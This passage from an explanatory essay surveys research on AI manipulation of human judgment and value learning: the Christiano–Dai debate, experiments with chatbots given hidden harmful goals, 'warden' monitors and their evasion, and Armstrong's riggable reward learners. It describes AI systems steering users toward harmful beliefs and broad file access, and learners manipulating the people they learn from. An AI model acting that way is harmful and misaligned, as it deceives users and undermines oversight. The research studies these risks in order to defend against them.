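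Christiano acknowledged that people, like computer systems, would vary in how well they protected themselves against manipulation. He expected the most easily manipulated people to lose their influence over the future during the transition to advanced AI. He thought they would often regain it later, for instance through states that still cared about their welfare. A value learner that followed this pattern would, for some time, learn least from the people who most needed protection.

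### Choosing the most persuasive of several natural messages

Christiano made Dai's attack concrete by imagining an attacker that samples a few things a human might plausibly say and sends whichever moves the listener furthest toward the chosen conclusion. An honest person could have written any of these messages, and a listener who heard such messages at random would reach a view he could endorse. But the errors compound when the attacker always picks the messages that favour one side.

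Developers already have the tools for this. The 2025 British persuasion trial used a reward model to select replies in the same way, although its chatbots openly argued for a position.

If the effects of natural messages follow a bell curve, the most persuasive of ten random messages will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. About 6% of natural messages are at least that persuasive, so a single one is weak evidence of an attack. A defender that blocked every message above this level would block those honest messages too.

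Manipulation is easier to detect in a series of messages, because the average of several honest messages varies less than a single message does. An honest sender would have about one chance in 1,000 of averaging 1.54 or higher over four messages, and about one in 500,000 over nine. Christiano expected a defender to notice after a few instances that the errors were pushing in a surprisingly consistent direction, and to treat further messages of that kind as particularly harmful.

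A patient attacker can respond by selecting less strongly. The better of two random messages averages only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the defender would need to see about 30 of them to reach the same one-in-1,000 level of suspicion. If the messages' effects add up, the listener will have moved about 17 standard deviations by then, compared with about 6 after four messages that were each the best of ten. Weak selection over a long conversation therefore does more damage before the defender can detect it, which fits Dai's remark that the attack might go on for a very long time.

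These calculations also assume that the defender knows how persuasive honest messages would be on average, which it may not know on a moral question. If one side has better arguments, honest messages will also keep moving the listener toward that side. Christiano acknowledged that a defender as capable as the attacker can tell which of two messages is more persuasive, but never sees the candidates the attacker rejected, so it cannot tell whether the messages are surprisingly persuasive or good reasoning leads to that conclusion. He thought the problem could arise only when the right answer depended on something that other people knew and the listener and his AI did not, or when the AI ought to defer to a process that included those people.

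### Whether anyone can recognize a philosophical error

Dai's objections mostly concern this last case. Christiano had said that the right remedy depends on the attack. If a message would lead him to a false conclusion, the AI should explain the possible error, and if it contains a threat, the AI should help him follow his preferred policy toward threats. But an AI can explain an error only if it can recognize one. A program can check each step of a mathematical proof, but philosophers have no agreed procedure for checking moral arguments. Dai calls the missing theory metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and which kinds reliably lead to true conclusions.

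Showing the listener the best counterarguments would not solve the problem, because bad counterarguments can also persuade people. The listener's own AI would write the counterarguments, so his judgment would depend on which AI argued better. The AI that was supposed to learn his values would be helping to determine them.

Dai considered what an automated filter could do instead. Christiano's AI could perhaps model what Dai would naturally say, and treat anything unusual as a sign that another AI had manipulated Dai and was speaking through him. But people also change their minds honestly, sometimes in ways nobody predicted. Dai imagined his own AI warning him that if he voiced a new idea to Christiano, Christiano's AI would judge him more likely to have been manipulated and might block him. People would then have a reason to keep their most original moral thoughts to themselves, and moral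 progress would depend more on the filters' predictions than on what people thought.

He also worried that early mistakes in the filters could become permanent. To improve a bad filter, people would have to discuss what was wrong with it. But the filter might classify that discussion as an attack, and the participants could not tell whether a critic wanted to improve or corrupt their models. People might also ask their AIs to keep their present values from drifting, when neither could tell drift from philosophical progress.

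Christiano thought it better to look directly at the effects of what people said than to model the speakers and estimate whether they were malicious or compromised. This approach would treat an honest and a dishonest speaker the same if they sent the same message, and it would not penalize anyone merely for expressing a surprising opinion. It avoids some of the harm that Dai feared from filters, but still requires deciding which effects are bad. Christiano agreed that the two approaches would look much alike in Dai's example.

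Christiano also suggested limiting what the AI learns from such conversations. Dai was describing people trying to answer a hard moral question together, when none of them could answer it alone and some were sabotaging the effort. Christiano had first thought he meant people who were attacked while going about their ordinary business. For Dai's case, Christiano thought it more natural to tell the AI not to treat untrusted data as evidence about what is good, and to rely on carefully chosen data for new moral progress. The listener could still read and argue as he liked, but his AI would not revise its estimate of his values every time a stranger convinced him of something.

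This rule also prevents the AI from learning from honest persuasion. A man who turned against slavery after reading a stranger's pamphlet would still count as a supporter of it. Christiano replied that he did not expect people to do much moral deliberation during the short period of rapid technological change in his story, and hoped they could defer it until the period was over. He asked whether people would really wait, or would keep arguing on the internet and instruct their AIs not to protect them. This concerned him more than his other question, which was whether communities could recover their trust in each other afterwards.

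In a separate essay, Christiano proposed that AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people take their time deciding what they want. He admitted that persuasion did not fit the plan well. People need to talk to test their views and resolve their disagreements, but the same conversations give them opportunities to manipulate each other. They could instead deliberate in separate groups, but after a long time apart they might find it hard to trust each other. In the discussion that followed, he guessed that humanity would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through avoidable failures of deliberation and another 10% through harder ones. Dai thought the loss could easily exceed 50%, though neither had data behind his figures.

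### What Christiano's model leaves out

Christiano himself listed three complications. One is that nobody has defined the idealized deliberation that is supposed to produce X. Without a definition, the AI cannot calculate how far a message leads someone away from X, and the probabilities in the worked example have no clear meaning. Christiano was inclined to think of ideal deliberation as something people do together, which makes it harder to define. If X depends on conversations with other people, the AI cannot define it as what the listener would conclude if left alone.

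He also conceded that an AI deferring to a person is quite different from it treating her judgment as evidence. If she tells the AI to stop, it should normally stop, whatever it concludes about her considered judgment. An AI that applied the Bayesian reasoning to commands could disregard a genuine order because it concluded that someone had manipulated her into giving it. Allowing for manipulation is therefore safer when the AI is estimating what she values than when it is deciding whether to obey her.

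Other people's behaviour is also evidence about X, and an attacker may know things about those people that the defender does not. This remaining complication extends the private file to everyone the listener might learn from. By the end of the exchange, Christiano suspected this was Dai's worry.

Dai has not become more optimistic. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that defending against AI-powered manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades, so it may not be possible in time without a long pause in AI development. In the discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he adds that it is much easier to make an AI appear competent at philosophy than to make it competent, which would give people a false sense of security. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), he was still discussing superpersuasion and the need for metaphilosophy.

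Christiano's argument is sound under its assumptions, and it implies that a value learner should aim for a likelihood that includes the message and everything the attacker knew when choosing it. Nobody yet knows how to build that likelihood for moral questions, and Dai gives reasons why more computing power might not be enough.

### When behaviour reveals nothing about values

In the worked example, people who valued the policy still approved slightly more often than people who did not. A stronger manipulator could remove that difference. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) studies AI assistants that learn what their users want while other people and their assistants are present. Each assistant may have an incentive to manipulate another assistant's user, because this changes what the other assistant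 learns and does.

A longer online summary by Ward (2022) includes a theorem about the extreme case. Suppose a manipulator can make a target behave in any way it likes, and the behaviour it chooses does not depend on what the target wants. Then an observer can learn nothing about the target's values from her behaviour, because she would behave the same way if her values were different. In the worked example, this would mean replacing 0.95 and 0.85 with two equal numbers.

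If the manipulation does depend on the target, an observer who knows how it depends on the target can still learn something. For instance, some people may be easier to push into a certain behaviour than others, and the observer can then tell from the manipulator's choice what kind of person the target is.

Ward remarks that the manipulation need not happen, and that it is enough for the observer not to know whether it has. This is too strong for an observer who can put a probability on it. If a learner thinks there is a 30% chance that someone has made the person approve regardless of her values, her approval still raises its belief from 0.5 to about 0.68. Her approval stops being evidence only if the learner is certain of the manipulation or has no basis for judging how likely it is.

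Ward and his colleagues also propose a way to make manipulation less attractive, and illustrate it with an imaginary pandemic. Two teams, each of one person and one AI, make two types of vaccine. Each person gives the first type a weight θ between 0 and 1, and her team's reward is θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of doses made of each type. The AIs do not know θ. The people state which type they prefer, and the AIs then make either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. One AI can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the person on the other team withholds her true preference. That person's best response is to give in, and her own AI then learns nothing from her.

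Their proposal, the "shared value prior", has each AI assume all the people involved want similar things. In the game, each AI assumes the two people's values of θ differ by less than 1/18. Making 50 doses of each type is worth 50 to either person, whatever her θ. Making 90 of the first type is worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ is above 5/9, which is 1/18 more than one half. If the two people state different preferences, their values of θ are on opposite sides of one half and less than 1/18 apart, so both are between 4/9 and 5/9. Both people are then better off with 50 of each. The threatening AI can learn this only by hearing the other person's honest preference, so it has a reason not to silence her.

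This would not deter Dai's attacker, who has already chosen the moral theory and wants someone to adopt it. The AI in the vaccine game is instead unsure what its own user wants and aims to find out. The manipulation in the game is also a threat, which is much easier to recognize than a misleading philosophical argument.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a related objection in a comment on Ward's summary. An AI that keeps learning will eventually know about as much as it can about its user's values, and will then have no more reason to leave other people alone. Ward agreed that this was a problem and was not sure he endorsed the assumption, but he thought it was the right type of solution. The published paper adds that people's values may not be similar, and that an AI might interrogate people to extract as much information as possible. A learner that treats everyone's values as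 similar would also let a manipulated judgment affect what it infers about people the attacker never reached.

### Giving manipulable judgments less weight than they deserve

Christiano's AI makes the best possible estimate from whatever judgment it receives. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that this may be the wrong policy when manipulators respond to how much the estimate depends on the data. Their model applies to a search engine that wants to rank websites by their true quality, η. It sees only a measure x, which the owners of the sites can inflate. Owners differ in their gaming ability, γ, and they game more when the measure counts for more:

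x = η + mβγ

Here β is the weight the search engine gives to x, and m is how easy the measure is to manipulate in general. The engine gives each site a score of βx plus a constant, and its goal is to keep the average squared difference between that score and η small.

In one of their examples, m is 1, and quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated and vary equally. With the best choice of constant, the average squared error is

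(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from using too little of the data, and the second is the error from gaming. A search engine that studied websites before anyone had a reason to game it would choose a weight of 1. Once website owners respond, its error is 1, the same as if it had ignored the data.

The engine can then collect new data, estimate the best weight again, and repeat until the weight stops changing. The weight settles at about 0.68, where the error is about 0.32. Frankel and Kartik prove that a lower weight reduces the error further. The optimum in this example is about 0.59, where the error is about 0.29. Owners game less at that weight, so the best estimate from new data would be 0.74. The engine must keep the lower weight anyway, because owners would respond to a higher one by gaming more.

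At a weight of 0.68, the engine is making the best use of the data it has, so using a slightly lower weight would add almost no error even if the data stayed the same. But the lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the data more accurate. At a weight of 0.59, the error that would remain even with the best use of the data falls from about 0.32 to about 0.26. Giving the data less weight than their improved accuracy warrants adds back about 0.03, for a total of about 0.29. Below 0.59, reducing the weight further adds more error by ignoring useful data than it removes by reducing gaming.

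Gaming is harmful here because it varies between sites and the search engine cannot detect how much. If every owner gamed equally, the engine could subtract the effect and recover each site's true quality. The hidden gaming ability plays the same role as the attacker's private knowledge in Christiano's model. A developer who lacks that knowledge may do better to announce in advance that its system will give little weight to easily manipulated judgments, and to keep to this even when a particular judgment looks trustworthy.

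Frankel and Kartik's model differs from Dai's attack in three ways. The owners in the model manipulate data about themselves to get a better ranking, while Dai's attacker manipulates someone else. The model also assumes that manipulators care only about the result of the decision. Dai's attacker wants the listener to hold the new belief and pass it on, so he would still have some motive even if no AI ever learned from the listener's opinions. Finally, the search engine has a definite target, but a developer cannot measure the error it is trying to reduce if nobody can define a considered judgment.

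A developer with competitors may also find it hard to keep such a promise. Frankel and Kartik expect competing banks or colleges to use all the information in their data, because any that ignored some of it would be at a disadvantage. AI companies that compete to please their users may face similar pressure.

RLHF has a related problem with raters who deliberately misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that with existing methods, a single such rater can make the trained system arbitrarily bad for the group. A method can remove the incentive to misreport, but in the worst case its result must be k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of raters. Removing that incentive would not stop Dai's attacker, because a rater he had converted would report her new opinion sincerely.

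## Can another AI recognize the influence? Two experiments with human participants

Christiano's argument requires an AI that can recognize how a message affected its reader, and he expected a defender as capable as the attacker to be able to do this. Two experiments from 2026 bear on that expectation. In one, language models tried to predict how far a conversation had shifted a person's belief. In the other, a language model monitored a conversation and warned the person when it detected manipulation. In both, the manipulator was a chatbot that the researchers had given a hidden goal, so it acted like an outsider's agent or a product built to serve the interests of the company that made it.

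### Everyday advice from a chatbot with a hidden incentive

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Each person picked a question they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. The statement for the investing question was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. Participants then exchanged five to ten messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

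The chatbot came in six versions. Two had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on AI, and two had a prosocial one, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. The last two were neutral and were told to present the pros and cons. Within each pair, one version received a profile of the user's background, personality and moral values, and the other gave generic advice. At every turn, the four versions with an incentive could use one of three tactics drawn at random from the same set, or none. The set included guilt, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

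Ratings moved an average of 15.7 points, up or down. The median change was near zero because increases and decreases largely offset each other, and the standard deviation was about 22 points. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a person would move toward the harmful belief. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people, the average movement was 15.8 points.

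### Why detecting tactics did not reveal the effect

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score all 1,035 conversations using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and deception. They compared the scores with how far each person had moved. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores tracked the movement perfectly, and 0 that they did not track it at all. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of only 0.14.

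A detector of this kind classifies text, but the text's effect also depends on the reader. The same flattery may sway one person and irritate another, and a plain suggestion with no recognizable tactic may sway both. DeepMind's experiments had already shown that counting manipulative cues does not measure their effect.

The tactics are also hard to identify. Two trained annotators chose the same label for only 55% of 98 chatbot replies. On a sample of 17 conversations, they agreed much more closely about whether the chatbot was pursuing a hidden incentive at all. When people rated this on a five-point scale, the versions with an incentive averaged 4.5 and the neutral versions 1.4. A language model given the same instructions rated them 2.2 and 1.2, a much smaller difference.

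### Predicting the shift directly

The researchers then gave four language models the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. In the table, the average miss is how far off the predictions were, whether too high or too low. The average error is the predicted change minus the actual change, so a positive number means the predictions were too high on average.

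| Model | Correlation with actual change | Average miss (points) | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

These correlations are much stronger than those of the tactic detectors, but the predictions are still poor. Assuming that nobody had changed their mind would have given an average error of 15.7 points. Only GPT-4o clearly did better than that, and Llama did worse. Even GPT-4o's correlation of 0.46 means its predictions account for only about 21% of the variation in how people changed. Adding the person's profile noticeably helped only DeepSeek, whose correlation rose to 0.42.

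GPT-4o's correlation was highest, at 0.54, when the chatbot had both a harmful incentive and a profile of the user. All four models did worst, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.34, when the chatbot had a prosocial incentive and a profile. Shen and colleagues suggest that the harmful steering was more overt and so easier to recognize. If so, these models would be least useful against the subtle influence that worried Dai. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all four and may predict better.

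### What the errors would do to a value learner

Suppose a learner has only the rating a person gives after a conversation, and subtracts the predicted change to estimate the rating they would have given without the conversation. Any error in the prediction becomes an equally large error in the estimate. With GPT-4o's predictions, the estimate for a single person would be off by about 14 points, nearly as much as with no correction.

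Averaging over many people would not remove the models' biases, just as it does not remove a manipulator's influence. With Llama's bias of 2.8 points, the learner would conclude that the group agreed with the statement less than it did before the conversations, and with GPT-4o's bias, slightly more.

These biases are small on a 100-point scale, but they can depend on what the manipulator is doing. Llama overestimated the change more when the chatbot had a harmful incentive. A learner that relied on Llama's estimates would overcorrect the judgments that followed harmful steering. An attacker who knew this could argue for one side to make the learner infer the other.

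People also differ widely in how much an AI shifts their beliefs. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to rate their belief after every message from an AI that argued against their initial view. In a group of 84 people, 44 ended only about 4 points closer to the AI's side on average. The other 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partly back. Subtracting the overall average of about 23 points from everyone's shift would overcorrect the first group by about 19 points and undercorrect the second by about 21.

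The learner could instead subtract the prediction and treat the answer as less reliable. If the random error in an ordinary rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, its variance is 100. A prediction error of 20 points adds 400, for a total of 500, so the learner should give the answer one-fifth of its usual weight. This works only if the prediction errors are independent of the rating errors and have no bias.

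The models in the experiment also had the person's first rating, which a deployed learner often lacks. A learner with this rating could use it and ignore the second one, but would then discard anything the person had learned in between. Even a perfect prediction of the change in rating would not show whether manipulation or good advice caused it.

A learner could also simulate the listener. Moore and colleagues found that when ordinary language models played the listener, their simulated beliefs shifted more if the persuader merely repeated that a claim was true or false than if OpenAI's GPT-5 argued for its side. In one case, GPT-5's arguments left the simulated belief almost unchanged, while repetition alone moved it by 89 points out of 100. A learner that used such a simulation would discount people's answers after messages that had hardly affected those people.

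The researchers' own simulation keeps a network of related beliefs and treats each claim in a message as evidence for or against some of them. It did not overreact to repetition. But it was hardly better than an ordinary language model at predicting what people with similar starting beliefs went on to believe, with an average error of 14.3 points compared with 14.5. That comparison used one topic and 76 people, and the researchers regard it as a pilot.

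### A second model that warns the user

An AI that recognizes manipulation during a conversation can help the person before she decides, which may leave less for a learner to correct. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions with an AI adviser. They chose which of two candidates to hire, which files to let a coding assistant open, which business plan to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the decisions, selected at random, the adviser had a hidden goal and pushed for the weaker candidate, access to the user's entire home folder, the riskier plan, or a fund that paid the broker a high fee.

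Some participants also had a "warden", a second language model that read the conversation. After each message from the adviser, the warden either sent the participant a private note or sent nothing. It could not see the adviser's private reasoning or block its messages. The adviser was Gemini 3 Flash and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Advisers with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. Some people would have made that choice without any steering, so the first figure overstates the advisers' influence. The warden reduced their success by 45 percentage points in the investment decision, 39 in file access and 38 in the board pitch. The 19-point reduction in hiring was not statistically significant.

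The warden also made people suspicious of honest advisers, and correct decisions with those advisers fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. One note warned a participant that an honest adviser had raised doubts about a candidate right after the participant expressed a preference for him, which a good adviser might well do. In the investment task, the warden sometimes presented sound advice about expected returns as manipulation.

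Some of the lost "correct" decisions were harmless. In the file-access task, people who refused an honest request usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading the one file the assistant needed. In the board pitch, participants with a warden and an honest adviser chose the better plan more often than those without a warden.

Whether such a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. The warden prevents 35 successful manipulations per 100 decisions with adversarial advisers, and causes the loss of 8.6 correct decisions per 100 with honest ones. If these two outcomes are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of advisers are adversarial, since 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0) ≈ 0.20. Half the advisers in the experiment were adversarial. If the share is much lower in ordinary use, the warden would need to raise fewer false alarms.

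### Weaker wardens and simulated users

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulations in which language models took the user's place, across 14 scenarios that included voting and access to classified files. In the main set, a warden reduced the adversary's success from 34.7% to 12.3%. It also reduced correct decisions with honest agents by 14.8 points, a larger drop than in the human experiment. By the same calculation as before, about 40% of the agents would have to be adversarial for the warden to do more good than harm.

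The simulations compared wardens of different strength from the same model families. The adversary succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% of the time against a warden as capable as the adversary. Most of the protection therefore did not require a warden that matched the adversary, which is more favourable than Christiano's premise. A weaker model also protected people in the human experiment, though that experiment did not include a stronger one for comparison.

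These adversaries were easier to catch than a determined attacker might be. The researchers told them what to achieve, but did not train them to succeed or to get past the warden. Many of their goals conflicted with something a reader of the conversation could check, such as which folder a website project needs. A reader has no such way to check a misleading moral argument. An attacker could also test many messages on a copy of the warden and send only those that produced no warning.

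Giving the adversaries a profile of the user's personality and knowledge did not reliably help them, either in the simulations or with people. In the human experiment, the profile's estimated effect ranged from a 19-point loss in hiring to a 20-point gain in the board pitch, and neither effect was statistically significant. With so few people per scenario, the experiment could easily have missed a useful advantage.

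The simulated users also followed the warden's advice much more closely than the human participants did, so the simulations may overstate how well a warden would work.

### Two interfaces for showing manipulation to users

Two other experiments from 2026 tested warnings built into the chat window. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* adapted the chatbot from Shen and colleagues' experiment and always gave it a harmful incentive. From the third reply onward, the DISARM interface labelled manipulative replies, and users could open an explanation of the tactic and the incentive behind it. These disclosures greatly reduced belief change, as described earlier.

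However, DISARM did not have to detect anything, because the chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply and the interface read that plan. When the researchers had a language model identify tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.35 to 0.49. The experiment therefore shows how much people benefit from accurate disclosures, but an outside defender would seldom have the manipulator's plan.

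People who saw the disclosures usually did not confront the chatbot. They showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and questioned its motives in fewer than 5%. A learner that searched the transcript for protest would miss most of the effect.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used a detector that read the conversation. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that inserted manipulative behaviour at ten fixed points. For example, it flattered them, or described one hotel warmly and a better one in a single flat sentence. When the detector found possible manipulation, a cartoon dog barked, and a message named the suspected problem and prompted the user to reconsider.

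Users who could dismiss this message followed 53.7% of the steered suggestions, compared with 71.7% of users who received no help. In the hotel choice, 13% of them took the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 50% of those who received no help. Users who had to write a reply before continuing followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which did not differ significantly from either group. Users who were briefed about the tactics beforehand followed about 60%, which did not differ significantly from the rate with no help. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could detect only fairly large effects.

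The dismissable warnings changed people's decisions without making them measurably more aware of manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, although they always had a button for doing so. Asking people whether a chatbot manipulated them is therefore a poor way to decide which of their judgments to discount.

The detector agreed with the script on 92% of turns when the researchers selected it, but on only about 80% during the experiment. For users who could dismiss the warnings, it raised about 13 alerts in 28 turns, and about a third of those alerts fell on turns that were supposed to be harmless.

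| Study | Source of the warnings | Result without and with warnings | Effect on decisions with honest advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | A weaker language model reading the conversation | Adviser got its way in 65.4% and 30.4% of decisions | 8.6 points fewer correct decisions |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | The manipulator's own plan | Belief moved 15.3 and 3.3 points | Not tested |
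| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | A classifier reading each turn | Users followed 71.7% and 53.7% of steered suggestions | Not tested |

The reductions in the last two rows could partly reflect general distrust, because there were no honest advisers for comparison. At eight of the ten fixed points in the AI Watchdog experiment, users either accepted or declined a suggestion. Some of those suggestions may have been good, but a warning that made people decline everything would have scored best.

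### Warnings also move judgments

Wachowiak and colleagues could count correct decisions because they had fixed the right answers in advance. They told participants to maximize their returns, so the fund with the highest expected return was correct. But the warden strengthened some people's wish to avoid the worst outcome, and the researchers counted the safer choice as a mistake. If those people really dislike risk, the warden may have helped them act on their own values. This kind of scoring would not work for moral or political questions, because nobody could compile an answer key for them.

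The content of a warning seems to matter, at least to simulated users. In one set of simulations, the adversary's success was 23 points lower when the warden explained its concern and recommended an action than when it only reported a risk. But a more persuasive explanation also makes the user's decision depend more on the warden's view of the situation. Participants in the human experiment rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, even though it sometimes misled them about honest advisers.

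Wachowiak and colleagues note that a warden might be more biased against some value systems than others. If it flagged arguments for one side of a moral dispute more often than equally good arguments for the other, users would drift toward the second side. A learner that treated their judgments as protected from manipulation would then attribute the drift to the users' values. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call such a monitor "a second layer of persuasion" and want independent auditors to examine it. A value learner would need to include both the warnings and the messages that prompted them in its likelihood.

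## A learner that chooses whom to ask: the child, the parents and the career

In the experiments described so far, somebody else set the chatbot's goal. But a system that acts on what it learns about people's values can have its own incentive to shift their judgments, because some values are easier to satisfy than others. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) describes a conflict between following current values and learning future ones, which gives an agent an incentive to manipulate the learning.

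Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later worked out much of the mathematics with three researchers at DeepMind. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that learns its reward function while pursuing it, which is what "online" means here. The problem arises when people keep giving feedback to a system that is already acting on it. A developer who collects all the ratings before training the policy largely avoids the problem, because the policy can't alter ratings that people have already given.

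### One rule for learning a career

The paper's running example is a child who cannot decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, who names a career, and the child adopts that career as its permanent goal. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1, whichever parent the child asked. The child represents the AI system, and the parents represent the people whose judgments it learns from.

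In this paper, a learning process is any rule that turns a complete history h of actions and observations into a probability for each reward function R, written P(R | h). The child can ask either parent and hear either answer, so there are four possible histories. Its rule gives probability 1 to the banking goal if the answer is "banker" and to the medical goal if the answer is "doctor". The rule does not favour either parent or either career.

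The child then picks the policy π with the highest expected reward:

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

Here ξ is the child's prior, its beliefs about how the parents will answer. In this formula, the policy influences both what happens and, through the history, which reward function scores it. A child that expects the mother to say "banker" and the father to say "doctor" can raise its score from 1 to 10 just by asking the mother.

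### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. One concerns the average goal that the learner will end up with under a given policy:

G(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h) R

The process is unriggable if G(π) is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point in the history. Otherwise it is riggable. With two careers, G(π) depends only on the probability that the child ends up with the banking goal, so the process is unriggable if that probability is the same whichever parent the child asks.

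The other property is stricter. A process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule assigns goals to possible worlds μ, and the history matters only as evidence about which world the learner is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The learner's actions can affect how quickly it finds out which goal is correct, but they cannot affect which goal is correct.

The child's rule can fall under any of the three headings, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

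| What the child believes before asking | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

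If the parents agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. If all four combinations of their answers are equally likely, the child still cannot make banking more probable by its choice of parent, and it expects a reward of 5.5 either way. But its choice determines the outcome when the parents disagree. Take the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child becomes certain of banking if it asks the mother and certain of medicine if it asks the father. No fixed rule that assigns one correct career to each world can make both conclusions correct, because the world is the same in both cases.

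An unriggable process has what mathematicians call the martingale property: the expected next value always equals the present value. If e(h) is the learner's average goal after history h, then for every action a

e(h) = Σₒ P(o | h, a) e(h, a, o)

where o is the observation that follows. In the table's middle row, the probability of banking starts at 1/2 and moves to 0 or 1 after the answer, with an average of 1/2. In the bottom row there is no present value to preserve, because the probability is 1 if the child plans to ask the mother and 0 if it plans to ask the father. This is the property Christiano relied on when he argued that an outside attacker cannot predictably push a fully informed AI. Here it applies to the learner's own actions.

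### An unriggable process can still go wrong

In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may take an action that reverses the reward without changing the side it will play. The probability that the reward is for white winning is 1/2 with or without the reversal, so the average goal stays the same and the process is unriggable. Yet losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent does better by reversing the reward, and it then pursues the opposite of the intended goal in every game.

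An unriggable process that the learner can influence is also fragile. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong imagines that the learner finds a diary belonging to one of the parents. Suppose the child begins with all four combinations of the parents' answers equally likely and learns from the mother's diary that she favours medicine. The father still has an even chance of saying "banker", so the child now expects 5.5 from asking him and only 1 from asking her, and this true information has made the process riggable. For the child's rule to be unriggable, the two ways the parents can disagree must be equally probable, and few real discoveries would preserve that balance. If the parents are certain to agree, no diary can cause this problem, because whatever it reveals about one parent is also true of the other.

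Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, which is that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average goal after every history and the same probabilities for every observation. The two therefore lead to the same best behaviour, though the counterpart may need a larger set of possible worlds. In the later post, Armstrong illustrates this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears each answer as often as before, but it is now learning a fact, namely what the ghost wants.

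The fact need not be one that anybody cares about. Consider the paper's own construction for the parents when there is no ghost. If both parents say "banker", the child's goal is one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical reward. If they disagree, the goal is half of each reward. These mixtures average out to the right goal after every answer, but neither parent had them in mind.

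An uninfluenceable learning process can also lead to a goal that rewards manipulation. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, imagine a system that learns from books that happiness is good but cannot tell a real smile from a fake one. It persuades its supervisor that a painted smile would look attractive. The goal it has already learned gives it a reason to influence her, so it has no need to rig what it learns.

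### Accepting a loss under every goal

A riggable learner may choose an action that is worse by every standard it is considering. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right.

| | Reward under the banking goal | Reward under the medical goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
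| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But the child will have the banking goal if it asks the mother and the medical goal if it asks the father, so it compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. It would ask her as long as the penalty for doing so was below 9.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does it. A riggable learner may also avoid it if its payoffs happen to be favourable. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when replacing its reward functions, without changing the structure of the learning, could make the best policy accept such a loss.

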